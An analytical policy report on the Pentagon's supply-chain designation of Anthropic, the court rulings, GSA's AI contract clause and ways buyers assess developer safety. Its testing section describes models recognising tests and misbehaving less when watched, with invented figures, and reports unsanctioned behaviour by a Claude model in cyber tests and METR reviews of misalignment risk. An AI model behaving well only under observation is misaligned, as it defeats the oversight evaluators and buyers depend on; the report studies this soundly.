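| Actions reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's post, section 3252 designation | FASCSA designation |
| Whose conduct the statute covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive | Required | Not required |
| Claude's refusals | A problem with the commercial version, which Anthropic worked to fix | Evidence that training can block government tasks |
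| The overseas operation | Anthropic told the Pentagon it had no objection | The Pentagon could not be sure Claude would perform |
| Continued negotiations | A sign that the publicity, not the terms, led to punishment | A sign that speech was not the reason |
| Less drastic options | No evidence that officials considered any | A clean break was reasonable |

The statutory rulings are compatible. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, because that law's wording implies hostile intent and FASCSA's does not.

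The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, although the judges were reviewing different measures. A ban on all commerce with a company looks more like punishment than a decision to keep its product out of one department's work does, so the ban could be retaliation even if the narrower decision was not. But the same officials took both steps within a week. The record best fits a mixed explanation, in which Anthropic's refusal led the Pentagon to stop buying from it and its public criticism contributed to the Pentagon going much further.

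The courts also differed over how much harm the label had done. Katsas noted that Anthropic's reported value had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. Lin gave little weight to the company's growth in the spring, because her own order had been holding back the measures. Both have a point. Anthropic prospered even though the FASCSA designation stayed in force throughout, but the wider boycott never applied to customers long enough to show what effect it would have had.

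For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it, but civilian agencies may buy it. Contractors may not use Claude "as part of the performance of" a covered contract, but the limits of that rule are unclear. National Law Review asks whether it covers an accounting tool that supports the work indirectly. Some contractors may remove all Anthropic products to be safe. If many do, the narrower designation will have some of the effect of the boycott that Lin struck down.

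### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) also quotes its argument that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power". Anthropic further objects that Hegseth skipped the notice FASCSA requires. It says the majority excused this because a hearing would not have changed his mind. That reasoning would make the right to a hearing weakest against the officials least willing to listen. The company's other two arguments are that the ruling conflicts with the court's own due process precedents and ignores direct evidence of retaliation.

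In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, the legal scholar Frazier (2026) criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about.

Anthropic has had far more outside support than the government. Before the panel ruled, the groups that filed briefs on its side included former military service secretaries, 149 former judges, civil liberties organisations, technology trade associations and employees of OpenAI and Google. The Pentagon's only supporting brief at that stage came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026) reports that in October the former CIA director Leon Panetta, former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case. Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In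 Anthropic Fight* (2026) reports that in November a Trump-aligned think tank opposed a rehearing and cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI, but the article does not go into the details. The number of briefs is weak evidence of who is right, but the range of signatories suggests that worry about the ruling extends well beyond people who share Anthropic's views on AI.

The government filed its opposition to the rehearing request on 18 November. It argued that the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with contractors' reaction to the panel's definition. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed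 rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. The government's appeal against Lin's March order had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted the term that Anthropic had refused, which allows any lawful use of the AI. OpenAI says it can still prevent its AI from being used for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, because it supplies the AI only through the cloud and controls the safety stack.

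Supplying a model only through the cloud makes some uses harder, because a drone that has lost its connection cannot use a model in a data centre. This restriction doesn't rule out autonomous targeting, though, since a model in the cloud could choose a target and send the coordinates to a weapon while the weapon is connected.

The published text leaves open whether the safety stack or the lawful-use term takes priority when they conflict. Suppose an analyst asks the model to match a list of Americans against location records the government has bought, and OpenAI's filter blocks the request even though government lawyers say it is legal.

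If OpenAI's control of the safety stack takes precedence over the lawful-use term, the company can block a lawful government task while staff are working on it, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. If the lawful-use term takes precedence, OpenAI has to change the filter, and its safeguards last only as long as the Pentagon accepts them. The later amendment against "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans may help in this example, but it doesn't settle which term takes precedence in general.

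Amodei took the second view. In a staff memo that leaked in March, he called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about it as "straight up lies". He had just lost the business to OpenAI, which is a reason to discount his judgment somewhat. Outsiders cannot tell which view is right without seeing the full contract or a real case in which the filter and the term conflict.

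The agreement also casts doubt on the Pentagon's explanation for excluding Anthropic, since officials accepted a supplier that may have more power than Anthropic to interrupt an operation. OpenAI's filters fit Katsas's definition of manipulation at least as well as Claude's training does. The Pentagon might answer that because OpenAI signed the agreement, the Pentagon has a contractual right to complain, which it lacked against Anthropic. That difference is real, but it concerns the supplier's consent and does not make the software more dependable.

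### What each position can take from the case

The dispute offers supporters of a safety preference little direct evidence, since no official rewarded or penalised anyone for guarding models well. It does show that the safeguards most exposed to a hostile buyer are those that limit the buyer's own conduct. The Pentagon wanted to remove such limits, while Lin's account of the negotiations mentions no complaint about Anthropic's protection against theft. Official approval also disappeared quickly, which is a problem for supporters who hope that contracts will preserve these limits. Anthropic went from a $200 million award to a designation in under eight months, with the same two bans in place throughout.

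Those who want agencies to buy on capability can claim both courts' support for the basic right to choose another supplier. But the Pentagon could have done that by ending its agreement with Anthropic and buying from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The best argument for going further is that Claude had reached classified networks through Palantir, so ending Anthropic's own agreement would not have removed it. But the Pentagon could have told Palantir to use a different model on its contracts. That would have taken longer than Hegseth's approach, but it would have addressed the concern about reliability without labelling Anthropic a security risk.

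Critics who oppose giving governments this leverage often treat the case as a warning, and it does confirm their assumption that officials will use purchasing power to change safeguards that get in their way. But it is not an example of officials abusing a safety preference, because Hegseth used statutes that Congress wrote to deal with sabotage and similar threats.

The D.C. Circuit's reading of FASCSA will apply under later governments unless a court or Congress changes it. In Rozenshtein's example, a future president could use the statute against xAI if the company refused to support asylum processing. An administration that cared about safety could also use it against a careless developer, because FASCSA covers sabotage by "any person", which includes a thief or foreign spy who gets into a badly protected company and tampers with its model. That use would probably survive even if the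 full court adopted Henderson's narrower reading, because she thinks the law is meant to address sabotage.

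## How purchasing rules have been written and what limits officials

While Anthropic and the Pentagon were in court, GSA was writing a standard AI clause for civilian contracts. It published two drafts, took comments on both and dropped the terms that had most alarmed developers. Hegseth, by contrast, issued his any-lawful-use order in one paragraph of a memo. The GSA clause is therefore better evidence on whether ordinary procedure can restrain officials who set conditions for AI developers.

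### The March draft

GSA released its first draft on 6 March 2026, a week after Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a contractor would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use its AI "for any lawful Government purpose". The AI also "must not refuse" a request because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or of the company behind the model. The clause would have overridden any conflicting terms in the contractor's commercial agreements. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* describes the draft as turning the Pentagon's demand of one company into a standard term for every AI vendor. Companies on the GSA schedule would have had 60 days to accept the clause or lose their place.

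GSA added that the ban on refusals did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents could have kept refusing them. But if the developer had chosen to put a separate filter around the model, that filter would have had to let lawful government requests through. This would have weakened protection, because users can sometimes get around a model's trained refusals, and the filter is meant to catch those cases.

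The draft also let an agency and a supplier agree to change the licence and the ban on refusals for a particular order. A health agency that was happy with a developer's restrictions could have agreed to keep them, but the supplier would have needed the agency's consent for each order.

The other controversial part was the "unbiased AI principles", which President Trump had introduced in a 2025 executive order on the language models that agencies buy. Contractors had to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their AI was truthful and was a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". GSA gave "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of the "ideological dogmas" the AI must not favour. The government could test the AI at any time with its own benchmarks, which it did not have to show the supplier. If an agency ended a contract because the supplier violated the principles, the supplier would have owed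 the reasonable costs of shutting the system down.

If asked, suppliers would also have had to implement, as far as possible, any AI directive that OMB issued during the contract. A new administration could therefore have changed every supplier's obligations without negotiating.

A few terms would have pleased supporters of a safety preference. Suppliers had to report any change that materially weakened the model's guardrails within seven days of identifying it, and the government could include safety in its tests.

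### From the summer redraft to the final clause

GSA published the second draft of its AI clause on 17 June and accepted comments until 3 August. It issued the final clause on 28 September, and contracting officers have had to include it in new solicitations since 19 October. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first two drafts, and *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (Mondaq, 2026) compares the June draft with the final clause.

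| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any AI supplied to the government or used in the work | Any language model that processes government data, with exceptions | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data directly |
| Government's licence | Any lawful purpose | Purposes set out in the contract or order | No reported change from June |
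| Refusals under vendor policy | Prohibited | Prohibition removed | Prohibition not restored |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles | Contractor must "ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Government may suspend use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Supplier's liability for shutdown costs | Reasonable costs | Contracting officer sets a cap | At most 25% of the affected order |
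| Foreign AI | Prohibited | Supplier must maximise use of American models | Same, with exceptions for open models and components |
| Conflict with vendor's commercial terms | Clause prevails | Clause prevails | Clause prevails |

Pullin and colleagues found that GSA removed both the ban on refusals and the any-lawful-purpose licence in June, which agrees with EPIC's reading of that draft. None of the later changes that Mondaq lists restores either term. Jones Walker, another law firm, says that paragraph (b) of the clause bans refusals. But that paragraph covered conflicts between documents in the March version and definitions in the June version, so the firm was probably describing the March wording and citing the wrong paragraph.

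Suppose an agency orders a model to summarise benefit applications and later wants it to compile profiles of the applicants from public data. Under the March draft, the agency could have done this if it was lawful, whatever the developer's usage policy said. Under the narrower licence in the June wording, the new use falls outside the order, so the agency has to change the order, and the supplier can refuse. If the original order had included profiling, the clause would override a usage policy that forbade it, so a developer has to read the scope of work before it signs.

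*GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) sets out GSA's general terms for commercial products, which offer some protection against a supplier's veto. After the award, a supplier cannot tighten its terms in a way that limits the government's rights unless the government signs a modification. An agency can therefore accept a developer's restrictions without worrying that the developer will add more during the contract.

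### What happened to the "unbiased AI principles"

GSA first made the neutrality requirement stricter. In June it removed the words "commercial efforts", so a contractor could no longer defend itself by pointing to its AI provider's normal practices. It dropped the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion but listed ways a supplier might introduce bias, such as through its choice of training data or its instructions to the model. Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to check how their AI handled politically sensitive questions. The redraft that let developers keep their safety filters therefore also gave officials a stronger basis for objecting to the models' output.

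GSA removed most of this language after the government received more than 75 comments over the summer. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors now have to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and that the model has to acknowledge uncertainty. Tillipman, who had criticised the earlier drafts, welcomed the change and said it reflected how unworkable the requirement had been (FedScoop, *‘Hallelujah’*).

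Some of the old requirement remains. Agencies can still ask for documents and test methods related to the "unbiased AI principles", even though GSA deleted the list that explained them, and the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, told FedScoop that she did not know exactly what that phrase meant and feared it could become a pretext for rejecting views that officials disliked. The executive order also still applies to agencies, so an official who wants a neutrality requirement can justify one without GSA's clause.

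Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final wording left "a little bit of room" to pressure a vendor but much less than before. He welcomed the new right to suspend a model at any time, because AI tools can behave unexpectedly. This right is valuable if a model starts leaking personal data and the agency has no time to prove a breach. But officials no longer need a performance problem to stop using a model, so a developer that suspected political motives would have no stated reason to challenge.

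### What commenters asked for and what they got

In their comments, civil liberties organisations worried about political pressure and surveillance, while contractors worried mainly about cost, ownership and liability. Both groups disliked the March licence and the ban on refusals, which may help explain why those terms disappeared first.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove or narrow the "unbiased AI principles" | Mostly granted |
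| Apply duties only to companies that handle government data | Granted |
| Exempt open models from supply-chain duties | Partly granted |
| Phase the clause in | Three weeks between publication and mandatory use |
| Disclose the government's tests in advance | No reported change from June |
| Withdraw the rule | Refused |

Nvidia had argued that obligations should "follow the data", and GSA largely adopted this approach in the final clause. BSA, the software trade association, wanted GSA to lift its restrictions on foreign open-source components. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, asked for a phased timetable and said the duties were unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GSA lifted the foreign-control requirements for open-source components and for models whose developers publish their code and training data as well as the weights,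 but kept them for models whose developers publish only the weights.

In *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), ACT asked GSA to disclose its benchmarks when it signs a contract and to give suppliers time to fix problems. The June draft partly met these requests by requiring GSA to reveal a benchmark if it used biased outputs as grounds for acting against a supplier. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the draft also required GSA to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause. Under the final clause, an official can avoid that wait by suspending the model, which is allowed at any time.

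In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wanted contracting officers to document their findings before inserting the clause. A written finding would have made it harder to use the clause selectively against a supplier that officials disliked. GSA instead let officers decide whether to add the clause to existing contracts.

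The comment process worked well as a check on GSA, but it was not binding. GSA issued the final clause as a "class deviation", a change to its own rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking and lasts until GSA rescinds it or completes the rulemaking. Tillipman had no objection, reasoning that agencies had gone too long without adequate AI protections and that industry had had a fair chance to respond. McSherry thought GSA should have finished the formal process first. Her objection matters more for the next version of the clause than for this one, because an administration that wanted the March terms back could try to restore them through another deviation without publishing a draft.

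### What the final clause does for safety

The final clause gives agencies useful information about the models they already use. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), suppliers must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model and report materially weaker guardrails within seven days. They must also provide a way for staff to oversee the model and intervene. MeriTalk reports that when a model works through several steps, the agency gets a summary of the recorded steps but not an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

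These duties are hardest for companies that build products on someone else's model. Mondaq gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and gets its AI through a standard online agreement it cannot negotiate. If the developer weakens a filter, the company may not know. The final clause requires the company to use "best efforts" to vet subcontractors that handle government data, and lets it rely on their attestations and existing audits. A small company can realistically do this, but a developer's attestation proves little unless somebody checks it.

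Like other contract clauses, GSA's gives bidders no extra marks for better safeguards. Its main value for a safety preference comes in later purchases, because an agency that collects notices of weakened guardrails for two years will have a better record of each supplier when it next compares bids. This depends on the agency keeping the notices and the suppliers reporting honestly.

### California and the European Union

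California took another approach in March 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom issued Executive Order N-5-26. It calls for companies that sell AI to the state to certify their safeguards, and it gave state agencies 120 days to make recommendations. It also has the state review federal supply-chain designations itself instead of just adopting them.

A company with good safeguards can easily certify that it has them, but so can a careless one if nobody checks its answers. Unless the state asked about specific safeguards, demanded evidence and dropped suppliers that gave false answers, certification would mostly favour companies with good lawyers rather than safer developers.

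The review of federal designations protects against political misuse by the federal government. A company that the Pentagon had excluded for refusing its terms could still sell to California's hospitals and tax offices, which would limit the company's financial losses. The review would protect the company less from losing business with contractors that work for both governments and prefer to remove the excluded product everywhere. It also gives state officials discretion. A governor who opposes the president may be too quick to dismiss a designation that rests on real evidence of sabotage, so the state should have to publish its reasons when it disagrees.

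In the European Union, legislation settles more of these questions before a buyer gets involved. A community of public buyers supported by the European Commission publishes model contract clauses for AI, which it updated in March 2025. Buyers may use a full version for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who receives public benefits, and a lighter version for others. The full version turns duties in the EU's AI Act into contract terms that require suppliers to manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, allow human oversight, and meet accuracy and security requirements. The buyer describes the system's intended use and can audit the supplier's compliance.

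A purchasing official who uses these clauses does not have to decide what counts as safe, and a new government in one member state cannot rewrite the Act. But the clauses are voluntary, so an official who finds them inconvenient can leave them out. They also focus on a system and its intended use, and the buyer learns little from them about how a frontier developer guards its models or tests them for dangerous capabilities. The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Europe's method offers no ready answer to the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

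### Limits on officials' discretion

A government that adopts a safety preference can set rules that stop officials from using it to punish developers they dislike, and other rules that stop them from approving developers with poor safeguards.

| Limit | Guards against political misuse | Guards against lax standards | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes | Yes | Developers can prepare for the test instead of improving safety |
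| Independent assessors | Yes | Yes, if developers do not choose them | Money, delay and a shortage of qualified assessors |
| Recusal during disputes | Yes | No | Loss of informed officials |
| Public findings | Yes | Yes | Risk of exposing weaknesses and trade secrets |
| Audit by the legislature's watchdog | Yes | Yes | Slow, and usually too late for the losing bidder |
| Statutory footing | Only if the wording is narrow | Only if the wording is specific | Hard to pass and to update |
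| Protection for sellers who openly restrict uses | Yes | No | Officials lose a quick way to remove a supplier |

Published criteria matter because an official who can choose which tests count after seeing the results can often find a reason to reject even a sound model. Suppose a sound model has a 5 percent chance of failing any one test by bad luck, and an agency runs 20 independent tests. The chance that the model fails at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. If the agency didn't publish beforehand which tests count, it can cite or ignore that failure depending on whether it wants to reject the developer.

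GSA has a reason to keep some test material secret, since a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to answer them. But the agency can withhold the questions and still publish each test's subjects, pass mark and weight. After rejecting a developer, it can show that developer the questions and write new ones for the next round. Replacing the questions costs money, but much less than litigation over a score that can't be explained.

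**Independent assessors** prevent the official who awards the contract from also deciding the score. President Trump's June testing scheme lacks this check, as Liu complained. But an outside assessor has a reason to be lenient if its income comes from developers, and to please an agency if it depends on that agency alone. The government could reduce both pressures by assigning assessors at random from an accredited list. It would still need enough assessors with security clearances, and a shortage could delay urgent military purchases.

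When Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making contracts depend on safety tests, one of the protections it recommended was recusal, meaning that an official in a dispute with a developer would not take part in judging that developer. In the Anthropic case, Emil Michael both negotiated for the Pentagon and wrote its risk memo. Someone outside those negotiations might have reached the same conclusion, but it would have been more credible.

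Michael also knew more about the department's needs than a substitute would have, but he could have given evidence to the person deciding without making the decision himself. The rule would have to cover only formal disputes, because otherwise a developer could remove a strict official by picking a quarrel with him. It would also do little when the hostility comes from an official's superiors, since any substitute for Michael would also have worked for President Trump.

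Publishing findings, which is the aim of the group's transparency rules, would let a wrongly rejected developer see the reason and answer it. It would also let outsiders object if the government had approved a developer with poor security. Agencies would have to leave out details that could help an attacker, but they could still publish which standard the developer failed, who assessed it and whether it may try again.

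GSA's own procedure for barring a company from contracts shows that officials can hear from the company first without bringing purchasing to a halt. According to Koses, the company gets notice, has 30 days to respond, and can ask to see the record. It can also present evidence and question witnesses at a hearing if it raises a genuine dispute over important facts, the case does not rest on a conviction or civil judgment, and the official is still considering a ban. The hearing officer then has 20 days to write findings. Anthropic had no such hearing before its designation.

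Koses also tells contracting officers to avoid repeatedly rejecting a company for the same past performance, since this can amount to an unofficial ban. A safety preference needs a similar rule. If 15 agencies relied on the same failed test from spring, a developer that had fixed the problem in summer would still lose 15 contracts. Each score should have an expiry date, and developers should be able to request a new test.

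**An audit by the legislature's auditor** can detect patterns that no single bidder can see. The US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, could compare safety scores with contract awards across agencies. It might find that companies whose executives had criticised the president lost contracts despite scoring well on safety, or that agencies routinely waived the safety test for a favoured supplier. A report published two years later would do little for the losing bidder, but officials who know that auditors will compare their decisions have a reason to make them consistent. The auditors would need access to classified contracts, or they would miss the purchases with the most at stake.

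Putting the criteria in a statute would prevent a new administration from changing them by memo, but it would not by itself limit officials. A law that told agencies to prefer "safe and trustworthy AI" could be read as broadly as FASCSA was in the D.C. Circuit. Congress would do better to name the safeguards that count, such as protection of models against theft, and let a technical body update the tests. Developers and auditors could then hold officials to a fixed text, though the list would grow out of date between amendments.

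**Protecting sellers who openly restrict how their AI is used** would most directly address what happened to Anthropic. Under such a rule, an agency could refuse to buy from a developer because of a restriction in its contract, but could not treat the restriction as evidence of a security threat or use it to bar the developer from other agencies' work. Judge Henderson's narrower reading of FASCSA would have had much the same effect. The rule should protect only restrictions that the developer discloses before the sale, because a hidden filter or an undisclosed ability to shut the model down is a security concern whatever the developer's motives.

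This protection would not make any developer safer, and it would cover restrictions unrelated to safety. In Rozenshtein's example, xAI could openly refuse to support asylum processing and keep its other federal contracts. The government would bear the cost of finding another supplier for that work. Officials might also take longer to remove a restricted model that had reached government systems through a contractor, as Claude did through Palantir, because they would have to change each contract instead of issuing one designation. A secretary could easily withdraw a department policy that promised this protection, so developers could rely on the protection only if Congress amended FASCSA.

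## Whether buyers can tell which developer is safer

In the tender between Alder and Birch, an evaluator who overrated Birch's safety by 17 marks out of 100 picked the wrong company. To avoid such errors, a purchasing office can draw on vendors' own reports, frontier safety frameworks, published ratings, government tests and outside audits, but a vendor can do well on any of these without being safer.

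### What vendors report about themselves

The easiest evidence to collect is a form that the vendor fills in. The Federation of American Scientists wants US states to require one, and more than 300 public bodies already use a fact sheet from the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments. The fact sheet has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, test results and intended use.

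In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) looked at whether the answers help buyers. They interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers also scored 39 completed fact sheets from 1 to 3 for how much information each sheet gave.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 fact sheets got the top mark for this. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark. Performance results were missing from 21, although 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as word error rate. No vendor reported results on a public dataset. One wrote "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but an agency cannot compare that figure with a competitor's, because a better product tested on harder questions might score only 80 percent.

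The coalition publishes the fact sheets, so vendors treat them partly as advertising and leave out anything a competitor could use. Many vendors also build on another company's model and don't know how that company trained it. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a fact sheet is complete, so a vendor can satisfy them by giving a confident answer in every box.

Frontier developers might disclose more than the interviewed vendors did. Those vendors had at most 200 employees and were answering voluntarily and in public. A large developer that answered in confidence, with a contractual penalty for false statements, would have less reason to be vague. Kuehnert and colleagues do not settle whether compulsory disclosure works better. They advise agencies to use the fact sheet to start a conversation and to rely on pilots, testing and independent audits to judge the technology.

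Frontier developers already publish much longer safety reports, but a frank report can make its developer look worse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, summarizes the main changes in a 186-page report from Anthropic. The company had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers. An evaluator who deducted marks for admitted faults would rank Anthropic below a company that had never looked for faults.

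A company that is frank about safety isn't necessarily careful either. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches. He resigned in 2026 and said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", according to the blogger thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

### What safety frameworks commit developers to

A frontier safety framework covers the whole company, so it should be more useful to a buyer who wants to reward careful developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria, including whether the company has an executive in charge of risk and whether it defines how much risk it will accept.

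Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best commitments from across the twelve frameworks would have scored 54 percent.

Stelling and colleagues gave companies marks for making a commitment, without assessing its quality or whether the company kept it. A developer with a median score could therefore triple it by copying the best passages from its competitors, without hiring any more safety researchers. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are low partly because AI developers are being compared with much older industries.

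Their findings on vague wording are more useful to a buyer than the ranking. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining the risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how anyone would measure them. Several companies judge their own risk relative to competitors, so all of them could lower their standards together. California law may encourage vagueness, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and violations of precise promises are easier to detect. A government that gave credit for precise commitments would offset some of that disadvantage.

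In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined the framework OpenAI published in April 2025. They classified its provisions by how strongly each pushes people at OpenAI to act, on a scale from allowing an action to demanding it. They found requests for tests of biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, but no demands. OpenAI's chief executive could reject the advice of the company's internal safety group or decide without it. A board committee oversaw those decisions, but the chief executive helped lead it.

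The method accounts for some of this result. Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is only a PDF, but by that standard no voluntary policy could require anything. They also count 21 of 24 risk categories as low priorities for OpenAI, but these include discrimination and environmental harm, which a policy on catastrophic risks would not normally cover.

The chief executive's power to override the safety group is a better basis for comparing companies, because a buyer can ask every bidder who can stop a release. That power seems to have outlasted the 2025 version, since outside reviewers were still urging OpenAI to remove it in July 2026.

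Developers can also rewrite their frameworks after winning a contract. Anthropic replaced its framework in 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company can change it at any time. An agency that gives bidders credit for their frameworks should therefore write the relevant commitments into the contract.

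### Published ratings

Ratings save a purchasing office from reading all these documents itself. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. They drew on public material and companies' survey answers, with a cut-off of 3 June. The grades run from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 on the index. xAI scored 0.65, an F, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. These are the four developers that sell directly to the US government.

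The gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores is small for a panel of seven reviewers. If every reviewer's overall grade counted equally, one reviewer changing a company's grade by a full letter would move that company's score by 1/7, or about 0.14. Three such changes would be enough to reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI. Bringing xAI level with Anthropic would take about 14 such changes, or two letters from every reviewer. The Index is therefore reasonable evidence that xAI's practices are weaker than the other three companies', but poor evidence for choosing among those three. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so buyers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

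Companies can raise their scores by publishing more. The institute lists improvements that it thinks would take "relatively modest effort", and the first for several companies is to publish a full safety framework. Publishing one would help outsiders hold the company to account, but it would not immediately make its models safer. eWeek also warns that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

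A developer can also rank highly while lowering its standards. The reviewers found that the top four companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have replaced it. An agency that simply preferred the highest-ranked bidder would have rewarded Anthropic in a year when the company weakened its commitments.

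The Index is also a problem for military buyers because its reviewers treated the industry's move into military work as a source of harm and criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". A defence ministry that used the overall score would therefore mark companies down for doing military work. It could instead use the grades for individual areas, or only the indicators that concern protection of third parties.

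The Future of Life Institute designed the Index to put reputational pressure on companies, and it has campaigned for stricter purchasing rules. Neither fact makes the grades wrong, but a losing bidder would cite both in a legal challenge.

### Government tests

Government testers can examine a model before its release and use secret information about weapons and cyberattacks. CAISI does this in the United States, but its agreements with developers are voluntary, so it depends on their cooperation.

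A developer could pass a test of dangerous capabilities because its model is too weak to plan a serious cyberattack, even if its filters and security are poor. To compare safeguards, testers would also have to attack the filters on the version of each company's model that the agency will receive.

Testing a model and its safeguards takes a lot of skilled work, so a testing office's budget limits how much it can tell buyers. Suppose an office has 20 evaluators who each spend 40 weeks a year on tests, and a thorough test of one model and its safeguards takes four of them five weeks. The office can then do 40 tests a year. If five developers each release six models a year, it can test all 30. If each model also has a government version with different safeguards, there are 60 to test, and the office has to skip a third of them or test less thoroughly.

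More money would not solve the problem of models that recognise tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had.

If models behave well whenever they recognise a test, the worse of two models can get the better result. The following figures are invented.

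| Model | Misbehaves when it does not suspect a test | Tests it recognises | Misbehaviour that testers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 in 1,000 tasks | 90% | 1 in 1,000 tasks |
| B | 5 in 1,000 tasks | 20% | 4 in 1,000 tasks |

Model A misbehaves twice as often as model B in real use but looks four times safer in tests. Testers can look for signs that a model has detected a possible test, but may miss them.

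Government tests still find real problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentions that the UK AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned behaviour by Claude Mythos 5 during the institute's own cyber tests. A serious fault found in testing gives a buyer good reason to hesitate, but a clean result is much weaker evidence, especially for ranking developers that have all passed.

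### What outside reviewers learned about Anthropic

An auditor can examine a developer's internal workings as well as its models. Anthropic has let METR do this several times, and METR's reviews show how much a buyer could learn about a developer known for its safety work.

| Published | Main evidence METR used | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Anthropic's February risk report and some non-public material | The report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low |
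| October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of its August risk report | The risk from misaligned models was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| November 2026 | The same report and extensive internal data | The risk from automated research was low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that Anthropic's argument in February relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Someone who read only Anthropic's conclusion would have seen the risk described as "very low" and had no reason to ask what evidence supported it.

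In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment had been low in July. But they attributed the low risk more to the models' limits than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

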